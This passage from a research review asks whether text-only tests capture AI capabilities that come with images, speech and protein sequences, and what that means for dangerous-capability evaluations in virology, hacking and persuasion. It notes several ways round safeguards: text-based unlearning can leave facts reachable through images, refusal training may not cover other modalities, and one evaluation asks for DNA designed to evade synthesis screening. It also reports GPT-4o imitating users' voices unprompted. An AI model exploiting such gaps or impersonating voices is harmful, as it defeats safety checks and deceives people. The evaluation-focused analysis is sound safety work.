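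Large language models don't start out as dependent on position as the small one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine text models with 2 to 72 billion weights and found that they mixed all three methods. When one of the models was given a list of 20 groups, position mostly determined its behavior near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of it in the middle.

Buzeta and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen and calculated the strength of symbolic binding relative to positional binding:

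| Generation | Text-only model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

All three text-only models relied more on content than on position, since their ratios are above 1. The vision-language models' ratios are higher still, which fits the hypothesis. But the ratio also rose by 0.601 between the text-only Qwen 2.5 and the text-only Qwen 3, nearly as much as the 0.644 between Qwen 3 and Qwen3-VL. Training changes other than visual training can evidently shift a model toward symbolic binding about as much as the differences between Qwen 3 and Qwen3-VL do.

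### Removing the difference between text and images

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, by Qi Zhang, Bohan Wang and colleagues, studies full-size models and uses a different method. The researchers averaged a model's vectors for text tokens, averaged those for image tokens, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a vector v, the model's vision-language direction. They then gave the model written problems and removed this direction from its vectors as it worked:

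h − a(h·v)v

Here h is a token's vector at a given layer, and h·v is a number that measures how far h extends along v. Multiplying this number by v gives the part of h that lies along v. The number a controls how much of that part the formula subtracts, with a = 1 removing all of it. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·v = 2, and full removal leaves (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Removing a component in this way is called ablation.

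The researchers tested ten models from six families and mainly compared a navigation task with a logic task. In the navigation task, the model reads a series of steps and turns and says whether they lead back to the start. In the logic task, it evaluates expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". In Meta's Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one early layer lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6.

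Any damage to a model's vectors might hurt its performance, so the researchers also removed random directions. None of 101 random directions produced as large a difference between the two tasks as the real one. Removing a random direction usually changes a vector little, so this test is easy to pass. In a stricter version, they scaled 20 random removals to be as large as the real one. Removing the real direction hurt the spatial task 15.2 points more than the logic task, while the average difference for the random removals was −1.9 points. The effect therefore depends on which direction they remove.

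The navigation result is hard to interpret. The intact model answered only 42.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, which is below chance, and the drop of 27.6 points left it at 14.4%. A model that had lost its spatial ability but still answered yes or no at random would get about half right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the change on such tasks reflects a shift in the answers the model produces, not in its reasoning.

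Their perspective-taking test gives better evidence. It consists of written questions about how a scene would look from another viewpoint, each with four possible answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easier questions and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the harder ones, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model still completed at least 94% of its answers, so it had not simply stopped responding.

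### Introduced or amplified?

Visual training might introduce a representation that the text-only model lacked or amplify one it already had. To distinguish between these, Zhang and colleagues removed the same directions from text-only models. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B lowered its navigation score by 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 points when they removed it from the first eight layers of Chameleon. They conclude that multimodal training introduced Chameleon's reliance on this direction.

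This is weak evidence because Chameleon is not derived from LLaMA-7B; Meta trained it from scratch on text and images together. Two separately trained models can store the same information in different directions, so LLaMA-7B might have an equivalent representation that Chameleon's direction would miss. The paper says that researchers should expect a null result by default when they transfer a direction to an unrelated model, so getting one tells them little.

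The Qwen comparisons use more closely related models. Removing Qwen2.5-VL's direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered its spatial score by 18.5 points more than its control-task score. With Qwen3-VL-8B's direction, the difference was about 34 points in the text-only base model and 30.0 in Qwen3-VL-8B itself. The text-only models were therefore already using something similar. Zhang and colleagues call this amplification, but in the Qwen 3 pair the effect is no larger after visual training. It is more selective, since removal also lowered the text-only model's scores by about 5 points on every task.

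The effect varied across the ten models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction barely affected navigation, though it cut accuracy on questions about colored objects from 81.3% to 52.7%. In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, removal lowered the score on grade-school mathematics by 53.6 points, so the effect was not purely spatial. Seven attempts to find an effective direction in Chameleon-30B failed. When the researchers recalculated the direction from full sequences containing images, removing it hurt navigation 33.2 points more than logic. A failed ablation may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong direction.

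In at least some models, the direction also carries non-spatial information. Removing it lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy at recalling the colors and materials of described objects from 100% to 29%, although these questions involved no spatial relations. In another test, Qwen3-VL-8B had to keep track of objects as someone repainted them. Removing the direction lowered its score by 20.7 points after three repaintings and by 52.0 points after twelve.

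None of these experiments shows that visual training improved a model's spatial ability. Ablation shows that a model relies on a direction, but a text-only model might solve the same problems just as well by other means. *More Than Seeing* compared models trained with and without pictures, and it does provide evidence that visual training helps with some written spatial problems.

### Dangerous work that might use these skills

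Neither paper tested weapons or hacking tasks. Which kinds of dangerous work might benefit is a matter of inference from the skills involved.

Finding software vulnerabilities is probably the closest match to the retrieval task. A security flaw may be visible only to someone who connects a value set in one file with a function that uses it unsafely in another. A model better at following such links through long inputs could find more of these flaws. In biology or chemistry, the same skill might help a model combine details scattered across many papers and lab records.

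Spatial reasoning could help with assembling equipment from a written description or planning around the layout of a building. Many long tasks also require keeping track of things as they change, such as the samples in an experiment or the computers an attacker already controls, and the repainting test resembles this. The case is weaker for these skills because ablation shows only that the model relies on what was removed.

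Even a real improvement might add little to the danger. An agent with a search tool can look up where a program uses a variable instead of finding it within one long input. In laboratory work, the main difficulty may be hands-on skill, which neither retrieval nor written spatial reasoning supplies.

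## Do abilities learned from text carry over to images and speech?

Reasoning skill carries over well from text to images, factual knowledge carries over only partly, and a model has to learn perception from images themselves. Training a model on written math problems makes it better at problems with diagrams, but not much better at counting the mugs in a photograph. Speech is a simpler case because a spoken question usually contains the same words as a written one, though models tend to answer spoken questions somewhat worse.

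A text test can stand in for tests with images or speech when a malicious user can put all the information relevant to a dangerous task into words, because typing it will usually work best. The text score understates what the model can do when a picture or recording contains something the user can't put into words, or when the model can draw something it can't describe.

### Reasoning

Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025), in *VOLD*, improved the visual reasoning of a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without training it on any more images. They first fine-tuned it on solutions that a text-only teacher model, Qwen3-8B, had written to problems in mathematics, coding and science. Then they used reinforcement learning on written mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and pushing the small model's choice of each token toward the teacher's. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout.

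| Visual test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 22.9 | 31.8 | +8.9 |
| DynaMath | 42.7 | 50.7 | +8.0 |
| MathVerse | 31.2 | 37.9 | +6.7 |
| MathVision | 21.9 | 28.0 | +6.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, with the question inside the image | 27.1 | 32.0 | +4.9 |
| LogicVista | 40.3 | 45.0 | +4.7 |
| MathVista | 61.2 | 61.9 | +0.7 |
| MMStar | 55.9 | 55.2 | −0.7 |

Most of the large gains are in mathematics, the subject of the reinforcement learning. The model's score did not improve on MMStar, a general test of questions chosen to require looking at the image. On six of the eight tests, the model also beat two other models that started from the same weights and trained on mathematics problems with images. Those models had no teacher guiding them through their own attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that text is better training material than images.

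The first stage, fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, lowered the model's LogicVista score from 40.3 to 28.9. The second stage raised it to 45.0. Testing the model only between the two stages would have suggested that text training damages visual reasoning.

*Mage-VL* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on visual problems. Both models first trained on a large collection of images with text. One then received ordinary visual instruction tuning. The other was tuned on text-only mathematics and coding exercises, an approach the developers took from Kimi K2.5, using about the same number of tokens. After reinforcement learning, the text-tuned model averaged 54.28 across 24 visual benchmarks, compared with 48.96 for the visually tuned model. It scored higher on 19 of the 24, including all nine reasoning benchmarks, where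 its average lead was 7.9 points.

The text-tuned model led by only 0.6 points on general questions about images, and four of its five losses were in that category. Its worst loss was on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, where it scored 55.69 against 62.74. The results don't divide perfectly between reasoning and perception, though, since the model also did 14.6 points better at counting objects.

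The developers suspected that visual instruction tuning makes a model forget how to reason in text, which then limits what it can gain from reinforcement learning. If so, part of the text-tuned model's advantage came from avoiding that loss, not from what the written exercises taught it. Testing a third model with neither kind of tuning would help separate these two effects. Both models had also been trained on many images, so the result doesn't mean that text can replace training on images.

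A text-only training stage can make an earlier image test out of date, and image training can do the same to an earlier text test. This matters more to an evaluator than why the scores rose.

### Facts read and facts seen

Facts transfer less completely. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people, each with a name, an appearance and a favorite number. They generated 100 photographs and 100 written descriptions of each person for training, and kept one more of each for testing. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, an open vision-language model from Google, to name the people from either the photographs or the descriptions, and tested it on both.

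| Training material | Correct names from new descriptions | Correct names from new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Photographs | 62–68% | 100% |

(The ranges cover three models in each row, which also learned the favorite numbers in different ways.)

Random guessing among 100 names would be right 1% of the time, so a good deal of the knowledge transferred, and more of it from photographs to text than from text to photographs. But a model that had learned every name from descriptions still failed to recognize almost two-thirds of the people in photographs.

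The gap persisted in larger models. Versions with 12 and 27 billion weights were more accurate in both modalities, but accuracy in the second rose only in proportion to accuracy in the first. Prompting the model to recall what it had learned in the other modality made no significant difference either. Extra training on captioned pictures helped when they showed similar invented people, but not when they showed ordinary scenes. The model seems to need training that connects words with images of the particular kind of thing it is asked about.

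Wen and colleagues also tried to make the models forget the names by training them on the same people with different names. When they retrained a model in the modality it had learned the names from, its recall fell by similar amounts in both modalities. But when they used descriptions to retrain a model that had learned from photographs, its recall fell mainly on descriptions. When shown photographs, it could still name most of the people it had been able to name before.

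Developers who use text both to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and to check the result may therefore conclude that the knowledge is gone when a picture would still bring it out. The experiment used a crude method and 100 invented people, so the effect could be smaller in practice. Facts that matter in the real world also tend to appear in both words and pictures during training, which should make the gap smaller to begin with.

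### Drawing without being able to describe

Conversely, models that produce images can draw something accurately from memory but describe it wrongly in writing. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in writing. They graded both against the same list of details. The drawings got about 6% of the details wrong and the descriptions 45%. For the second Harry Potter film, the written description put a wand in Harry's hand where the poster has a sword, and placed Dumbledore and Snape in the background. About three-quarters of the errors in the descriptions were inventions like these rather than omissions.

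OpenAI has not disclosed how ChatGPT-5 generates images, so Aerni and colleagues repeated the experiment on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They fine-tuned each one to draw 600 invented faces from their names, changing only the weights of the language model inside it. Both models learned to draw the faces accurately, but they did barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about a person's hair or eye color.

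The result was the same with abstract pictures. Janus-Pro learned made-up words for shapes, colors, patterns and positions, and could combine them correctly in drawings it had never been trained to make. It put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its drawings, but when asked in writing which position a word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

The fine-tuning had taught the models only to draw, which helps explain why they failed to describe. But the failure still shows a limit of text tests. If a model has mostly seen an object in pictures, asking it to describe the object may greatly underestimate how well it could draw it, and the user may need only the drawing. Aerni and colleagues suggest that models might overcome this problem by drawing a concept as part of their reasoning. An evaluator can similarly ask for the drawing and grade it.

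A model trained to refuse harmful requests in text may also fail to refuse them in other modalities, but that is a weakness in its safeguards, not a difference in ability.

### Perception

Lee and colleagues attached an adapter to GLM-5.2 that let it process images without changing the language model itself, so their results show unusually clearly what a text model gains from sight. They tested it on BLINK, a collection of 14 tasks that depend more on looking than on knowledge, and compared its accuracy with and without the images. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 24.4 points on judging how objects are arranged and 20.2 on judging which of two points is nearer, but by only 4.1 on locating objects. It lowered accuracy by 14.1 points on judging which of two points on a surface is darker. The model did fairly well on that task without the image by relying on which answers tend to be right,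 but when it had the image, it reasoned its way to worse answers.

On the eight tasks that require comparing several images, including the images raised the overall score by only 1.8 points. The adapter had been trained on one image at a time. The model never gave a readable answer in 44.5% of its responses to these tasks, compared with 1.7% when it got the same questions without images. The low score therefore partly reflects a failure to answer.

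A more capable language model helped with some visual questions much more than others. Lee and colleagues attached the same encoder to Qwen3-32B, which is about one twenty-third the size of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 13.4 points higher than Qwen3-32B on MMMU-Pro, which requires college-level knowledge, but 1.7 points lower on the six BLINK tasks that use a single image. A third model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, scored highest of the three on those six tasks, but only 4 points above Qwen3-32B. The training and test settings differed between the models, so the comparisons are rough.

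Measurements inside GLM-5.2 suggest why. A simple classifier given only the adapter's output could tell which parts of a picture belonged to an object and which to the background. It scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. Most of this recognition had happened before the language model received anything, so a better language model could not have improved it much.

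Perception remains a weak point in much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with written ones. The 73% depends on the mix of questions, however, and the Google DeepMind researchers built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

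The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and four related versions of each question. The stricter score matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a model at work, though a malicious user who can try again may care more about the single-attempt score.

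In other tests, results depended heavily on what the model was shown. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category of spatial questions about real scenes. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. On simulated scenes, people still did better than all the untuned models. Scientific images are harder. The best model scored 64% on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), in which models answer questions about such images using code and image-inspection tools. Using the tools more did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but the two scored 60% and 59%.

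Evaluators could not have inferred any of these visual scores from a model's text scores. When a dangerous task depends on noticing something in an image, they have to test the model with images.

### The same questions in speech

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four open models the same questions in writing and as speech. All four did worse with speech. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B show how much the difference depends on the task:

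| Questions | Text | Speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 73.5 | 70.2 | 3.3 |
| Reasoning, all four tasks | 72.7 | 59.9 | 12.8 |
| Correct order of adjectives | 75.2 | 72.0 | 3.2 |
| Following directions | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Whether a sports statement is plausible | 64.8 | 56.8 | 8.0 |
| Who is telling the truth | 89.6 | 52.0 | 37.6 |

(The last four rows come from a separate run with different settings.)

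Most of the reasoning gap comes from the last task, in which each person in a chain says whether the one before is lying. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found a gap on this task in two models, which did no better than chance on the spoken version. The paper attributes this to the models losing track of which statement belongs to which person, a failure of binding. Prompting them to list the people first raised spoken accuracy by 16.4 points in the first model and 24.4 in the second. On the written version, the same prompt raised the first model's score by 8.8 points and lowered the second's by 4.4. The modality gap therefore shrank by 7.6 and 28.8 points with no new training, which suggests that some of the original gap was due to how the models were prompted.

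Harder reasoning seems to widen the gap between text and speech performance. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average gap was 3.1% on standard benchmarks and 19.7% on ones that require more reasoning. But a large gap is evidently avoidable with speech, since the paper's new design has an average gap of only 0.7% on the standard benchmarks and a smaller gap than competing models on the harder ones.

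Live conversation is harder still. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) had pairs of models work through the same scenarios by text and by speech. In one scenario, the text model Qwen3-8B shared 74% of the reasons it had been given, while the speech models, two of which are built on Qwen3-8B, shared 34% to 47%. The paper also cites Ray and colleagues' finding that commercial voice agents complete tasks at only 30% to 45% of a text model's rate when the tasks involve tools.

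These results are mostly reassuring about text tests, since overestimating what a model can do in speech is safer than underestimating it. A user who wants better answers can type the question or have software transcribe it. Transcribing first raised Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning score from 59.9 to 67.4 but lowered its general knowledge score by 11 points.

However, the text score is not a strict upper limit. Out of 1,000 reasoning questions, Hsu and colleagues found 233 that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly only in text and 107 that it answered correctly only in speech. Some of these differences will be due to chance, but the model would probably solve more questions if it tried each one in both formats than in text alone. On a set of questions whose answers depend on tone, pauses or background sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the audio than with only the text, partly because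 it formatted its answers differently.

### Attaching vision to a released text model

A developer that releases the weights of a text-only model can't control what others later attach to it. Lee and colleagues, who did not develop GLM-5.2, attached an image encoder from another company's model to it. They trained the adapter on about 131,000 conversations about images from public sources, then used reinforcement learning. When GLM-5.3 came out, they did the same with it, and the resulting model scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with images and 41.9% without.

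The developer's text tests indicate part of what such a combination can do, because the reasoning and much of the knowledge come from the language model. The perception comes mainly from the encoder and adapter, which the developer may never have seen. Outsiders can also improve particular visual skills with little data. Using 1,000 examples for each skill and leaving the language model unchanged, Lee and colleagues raised GLM-5.2's accuracy at judging visual similarity from 57.8% to 84.4% and at matching artistic styles from 53.8% to 76.9%. Neither change lowered performance on the other BLINK tasks. For a dangerous task that depends on images, a developer should therefore count adding an adapter among the elicitation methods available to a capable user.

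Developers can test this before release by training an adapter and evaluating the combined model. A cheaper way is to have an expert describe the relevant images in writing and give the model the descriptions. If the model still fails, its difficulty lies in something other than perceiving the images, and an adapter is unlikely to help much unless the descriptions left out something important. A success is harder to interpret, because the expert may have done much of the analysis while writing the descriptions.

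Even a careful visual test at release can become outdated. Someone can later attach a better encoder to the same weights, and the new combination may recognize things in images that the tested one could not. When the weights are public, outsiders can also retrain the language model itself, and the original text scores may no longer hold either.

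## Which dangerous capabilities depend on the modality of the test?

Modality matters most in biology, where photographs and genetic sequences hold information that written questions leave out. It matters less in hacking, because an attacker can do most of the work by typing commands. In persuasion, OpenAI's 2024 tests gave no sign that a synthetic voice makes an argument unusually convincing, but a caller can use one to impersonate someone.

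Sometimes a picture or recording carries information that no written description would contain, such as the sound of a particular person's voice. Sometimes an expert could have described the information in writing but a novice could not, so a picture removes a practical obstacle for the novice. In other cases, the picture or recording only presents the same task in another form, as when someone reads a written question aloud, and a text test is enough.

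### Photographs from the laboratory

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its questions cover problems that arise in practical virology, and many include a photograph or figure. Test-takers must mark every true statement in a list and none of the false ones, so lucky guesses are rare. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original study, scored 43.8%.

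Recent models score higher still. Besides the 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.55 for Opus 5. These differences mean little, because Opus 5 outscored Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 before Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Anthropic counts a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average, and all three models scored more than twice that. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* has since introduced a newer version.

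These scores combine questions that need an image with questions that need only text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test in which 172 of the 279 questions need an image. If Anthropic's version has the same mix, a model that got every text question right and every image question wrong would score 0.38. To reach 0.58, Mythos 5.1 would have had to answer at least 55 of the 172 image questions correctly, or 32%. That is above the experts' average on the whole test, and the true figure is probably higher, since the model is unlikely to have got every text question right.

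It may not have needed the pictures for all of them, though, just as GLM-5.2 could answer many MMMU-Pro questions without seeing the figures.

Reflection AI ran only the 107 text questions on Beam, its open-weight model for coding, reasoning and agentic work. That is a reasonable test of how Beam handles typed questions, but it doesn't cover image input, which outsiders could add because the weights are public.

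In a real laboratory, a photograph would help mainly by sparing the user from having to describe what they see. A virologist could usually describe a failed culture well enough to get help from a text model, but a novice may not know which features to mention. Some photographs also show details that even an expert would struggle to describe, such as the texture of a layer of cells.

It is uncertain how much this adds to the danger. In the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference. The leading models of the time could already accept photographs as input, but participants may have rarely sent any, or the models may have given poor advice about them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the earlier GPT-4o could sometimes interpret contamination in a picture of bacterial growth, but it often made mistakes on complex figures with several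 panels.

Developers have also begun to test whether a model can do laboratory work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation, built by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms. The same job would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once a run began. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be concerning.

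A simulator can report the state of the bench to the model in words and numbers. In a real laboratory, the model would have to detect a spilled sample itself. Unless the simulation includes camera images, a high score doesn't show that the model can do the visual part of the job.

### Biological sequences

Biologists write DNA, RNA and proteins as strings of letters, one for each chemical unit, so a "text-only" test can include them. But evolution and chemistry produce the patterns in these strings, and a model can answer many questions from the biology literature without being able to interpret them. In that sense, sequences are a separate modality from text.

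*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested which language models had learned these patterns, using 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea that almost nobody has written about. Each model saw the start of a protein and had to predict the next amino acid, the unit that proteins are made of. Tu then repeated the test with each protein's amino acids shuffled. Shuffling changes only their order, so the difference in accuracy measures how much a model has learned about the order of amino acids in real proteins. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones.

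| Model | Accuracy on real proteins minus accuracy on shuffled ones (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (protein specialist) | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B (protein specialist) | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.9 |

Tu infers, on good evidence, that Anthropic trained the newer Claude models on large numbers of protein sequences. The models did better on protein families with more known members, as the specialist models do. They could also predict 56 proteins that had no close relative among earlier ones and became public only in August 2026, after the models' training data ended.

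Fable 5.2's advantage on real proteins is three times that of Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1. English-language virology questions would be a poor way to detect this increase, because a model can learn the patterns in real proteins without learning any fact that a person would write down.

However, predicting the next amino acid is not dangerous in itself, and a model can do useful work on proteins without being good at it. Tu notes that GPT-6 Astra has ranked variants of the well-known protein SOD1 as well as a specialist model did, even though it also scored close to zero on the little-studied proteins. GPT-6 Astra could have learned about SOD1 from the many papers that discuss it.

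OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how GPT-6 models can also design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the laboratory results in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to them. Specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, reported 19%.

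The second experiment tested 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six existing small antibodies, and 128 of them (70%) bound. This was presumably an easier problem, since the original antibodies already bound to their targets. The first experiment is more instructive for evaluators. A general model that is weak at sequences can use a specialist tool for that step, so a test that withholds such tools may underestimate what a user could achieve.

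Developers now include tests on biological sequences in their dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic ran two such tests on Mythos 5.1 with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model analyzed and designed RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people who had taken the same challenge. In the other, the model predicted how changes to the protein shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, affect the shell's packaging, and Anthropic compared its results with those of specialist protein models.

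Anthropic uses these tests for CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, and the VCT for CB-1, its threshold for known ones. This division makes sense because help with photographs would mostly benefit someone repeating known work, whereas skill with sequences would matter more to a team designing something new.

OpenAI has trained separate models for biology. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, the first of them had a modest advantage over the general model GPT-5.4 on LABBench2, a test of literature review and protocol design. It did better on six of the eleven tasks. On a task developed with Dyno, GPT-Rosalind's top ten RNA predictions ranked at the 95th percentile of human experts.

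OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data. The model did better than GPT-5.5 on tests of beneficial biology and about the same on tests outside biology. OpenAI rated its biological capability as High but below Critical, the company's top level, and gave access only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

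OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, lists eight tests of biological and chemical risk for the next version. Four cover protocols, troubleshooting and general knowledge of biological risks. The other four are about how particular molecules and organisms behave:

- AAV packaging, as in Anthropic's test;
- the function of the human protein SHP2;
- the entry of coronaviruses into cells through the receptor ACE2;
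- the joint evolution of phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and plasmids (small rings of DNA).

This list gives much more weight to sequence and function than the VCT does. But comparing a Rosalind model with its general counterpart can't isolate the effect of training on sequences, because the further training on life-science data may also include papers and practice with scientific software. OpenAI would need to compare the Rosalind model with a version trained on the same material without the sequences.

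Grading is also difficult. An evaluator can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but needs a laboratory to find out whether a new molecule works. Anthropic still reports an older test in which a model designs DNA that must get past manufacturers' safety screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic intends to drop the test because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

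### Command lines and screens

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's hacking skills on 172 competition problems, using a version of Linux without a graphical display. The model typed commands and read the text output, for up to 30 rounds in each attempt. With ten attempts at each problem, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

A command line suits this kind of work. Source code is already text, and standard tools can turn network traffic and compiled programs into text. A web page usually comes with code that describes its buttons and fields, so a screenshot adds little to what the model could already read.

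The ability to read a screen matters when no such text is available. An attacker who controls another computer through a remote desktop may receive only a picture of its screen, and some older industrial equipment has a control panel but no command line. A person could look at the screen and type out what it shows, but that would slow down an otherwise automatic attack.

Anthropic tests hacking and screen use separately. Its four tests of cyber capability for Mythos 5.1 (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym) concern flaws in software. OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, is listed with the general capability tests. Another test gives the model malicious tasks on a computer, but the published summary reports how often the model refused them. Anthropic says computer use was one of the areas where the model improved most, along with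 scientific and engineering work at the command line. None of this establishes how often the model could complete an attack that required a screen.

It might do so much less often than its command-line scores suggest. Even strong models are still weak at perception, and small error rates compound over a long task. If a model read each screen correctly 98% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish a 50-step task only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). This estimate is pessimistic, since real agents can often notice an error and try again.

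For the most capable models, screen-based tests may no longer affect the overall rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Critical is the highest level, so a screen-based test can't raise Astra's rating. Such a test could still help OpenAI decide where to put safeguards, since a filter designed to detect malicious code might miss a malicious series of clicks.

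### Persuasion by voice

Before releasing GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI tested how persuasive the model was in text and in speech. The text study compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, and measured people's opinions on political topics. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough to put text marginally into the medium-risk category under rules OpenAI had set in advance.

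The voice study had more than 3,800 participants, all in US states without a competitive Senate race. Some listened to a recording and others held a spoken conversation, and the voice was either GPT-4o's or a person's. The AI recordings shifted participants' stated party preferences 78% as much as the human recordings did, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. One week later, the measured effects were 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI recordings. OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

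The two studies measured different opinions and compared GPT-4o with different human performances, so their results do not show that it was less persuasive in speech than in text. Measuring the modality gap would require presenting the same arguments to some people as text and to others as speech.

A voice adds more when the speaker's identity matters, because someone can sound like a relative in a recording instead of just claiming to be one in an email. In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported that listeners took an AI copy of a voice to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A test of written arguments can't measure how well a model imitates a voice.

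OpenAI recognized the risk of impersonation in GPT-4o. In testing, the model had on rare occasions imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI restricted it to a few preset voices and added a second system to stop any output in another voice. The model could also reply in about a third of a second, close to the pace of human conversation. That speed removes a practical bottleneck for telephone fraud, which otherwise needs a person on every call.

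The Claude models' output is only text, but users can feed it to separate speech software, so the lack of a voice limits the danger less than it might seem. A good enough text test still covers the model's part, which is writing the argument. In Anthropic's test of whether a model can run an influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the people they try to influence are simulated. Using real participants would probably improve this test more than adding a voice would.

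### How much of the risk do text tests capture?

The best argument for relying on text tests is that most of the remaining weaknesses of strong models don't involve seeing or hearing. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because it has few novel ideas, shows poor strategic judgment, misjudges technical quantities and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Turner quotes a report in which two specialists in pandemic science similarly found that GPT-6.2 Astra struggled to combine known biological concepts into new threats. Text tests can detect all of these weaknesses, and would also show if models improved.

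Text tests are also often enough to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as past the CB-1 threshold and applies the matching safeguards, so a higher score on questions with images would not change that decision.

This argument is weaker for models still below a threshold, as the red-teaming results for Mythos 5.1 suggest. Anthropic asked some of its science fellows and outside experts to try to get dangerous help from the model. The fellows found they had to use their own expertise to ask questions in a way that produced useful answers. The experts who write test questions have already done this work, so a written test may overstate how much a model would help a novice using text alone.

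A photograph would spare the novice some of that work. It would not help them notice a wrong dose or a mistake in scale, errors the red-teamers also found in the model's answers, so the effect could still be small. But CB-1 concerns people with only basic technical training. If a model falls just short of CB-1 in written trials with novices, giving similar participants a camera is the change most likely to alter the result.

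## What does testing a base model or an early version leave out?

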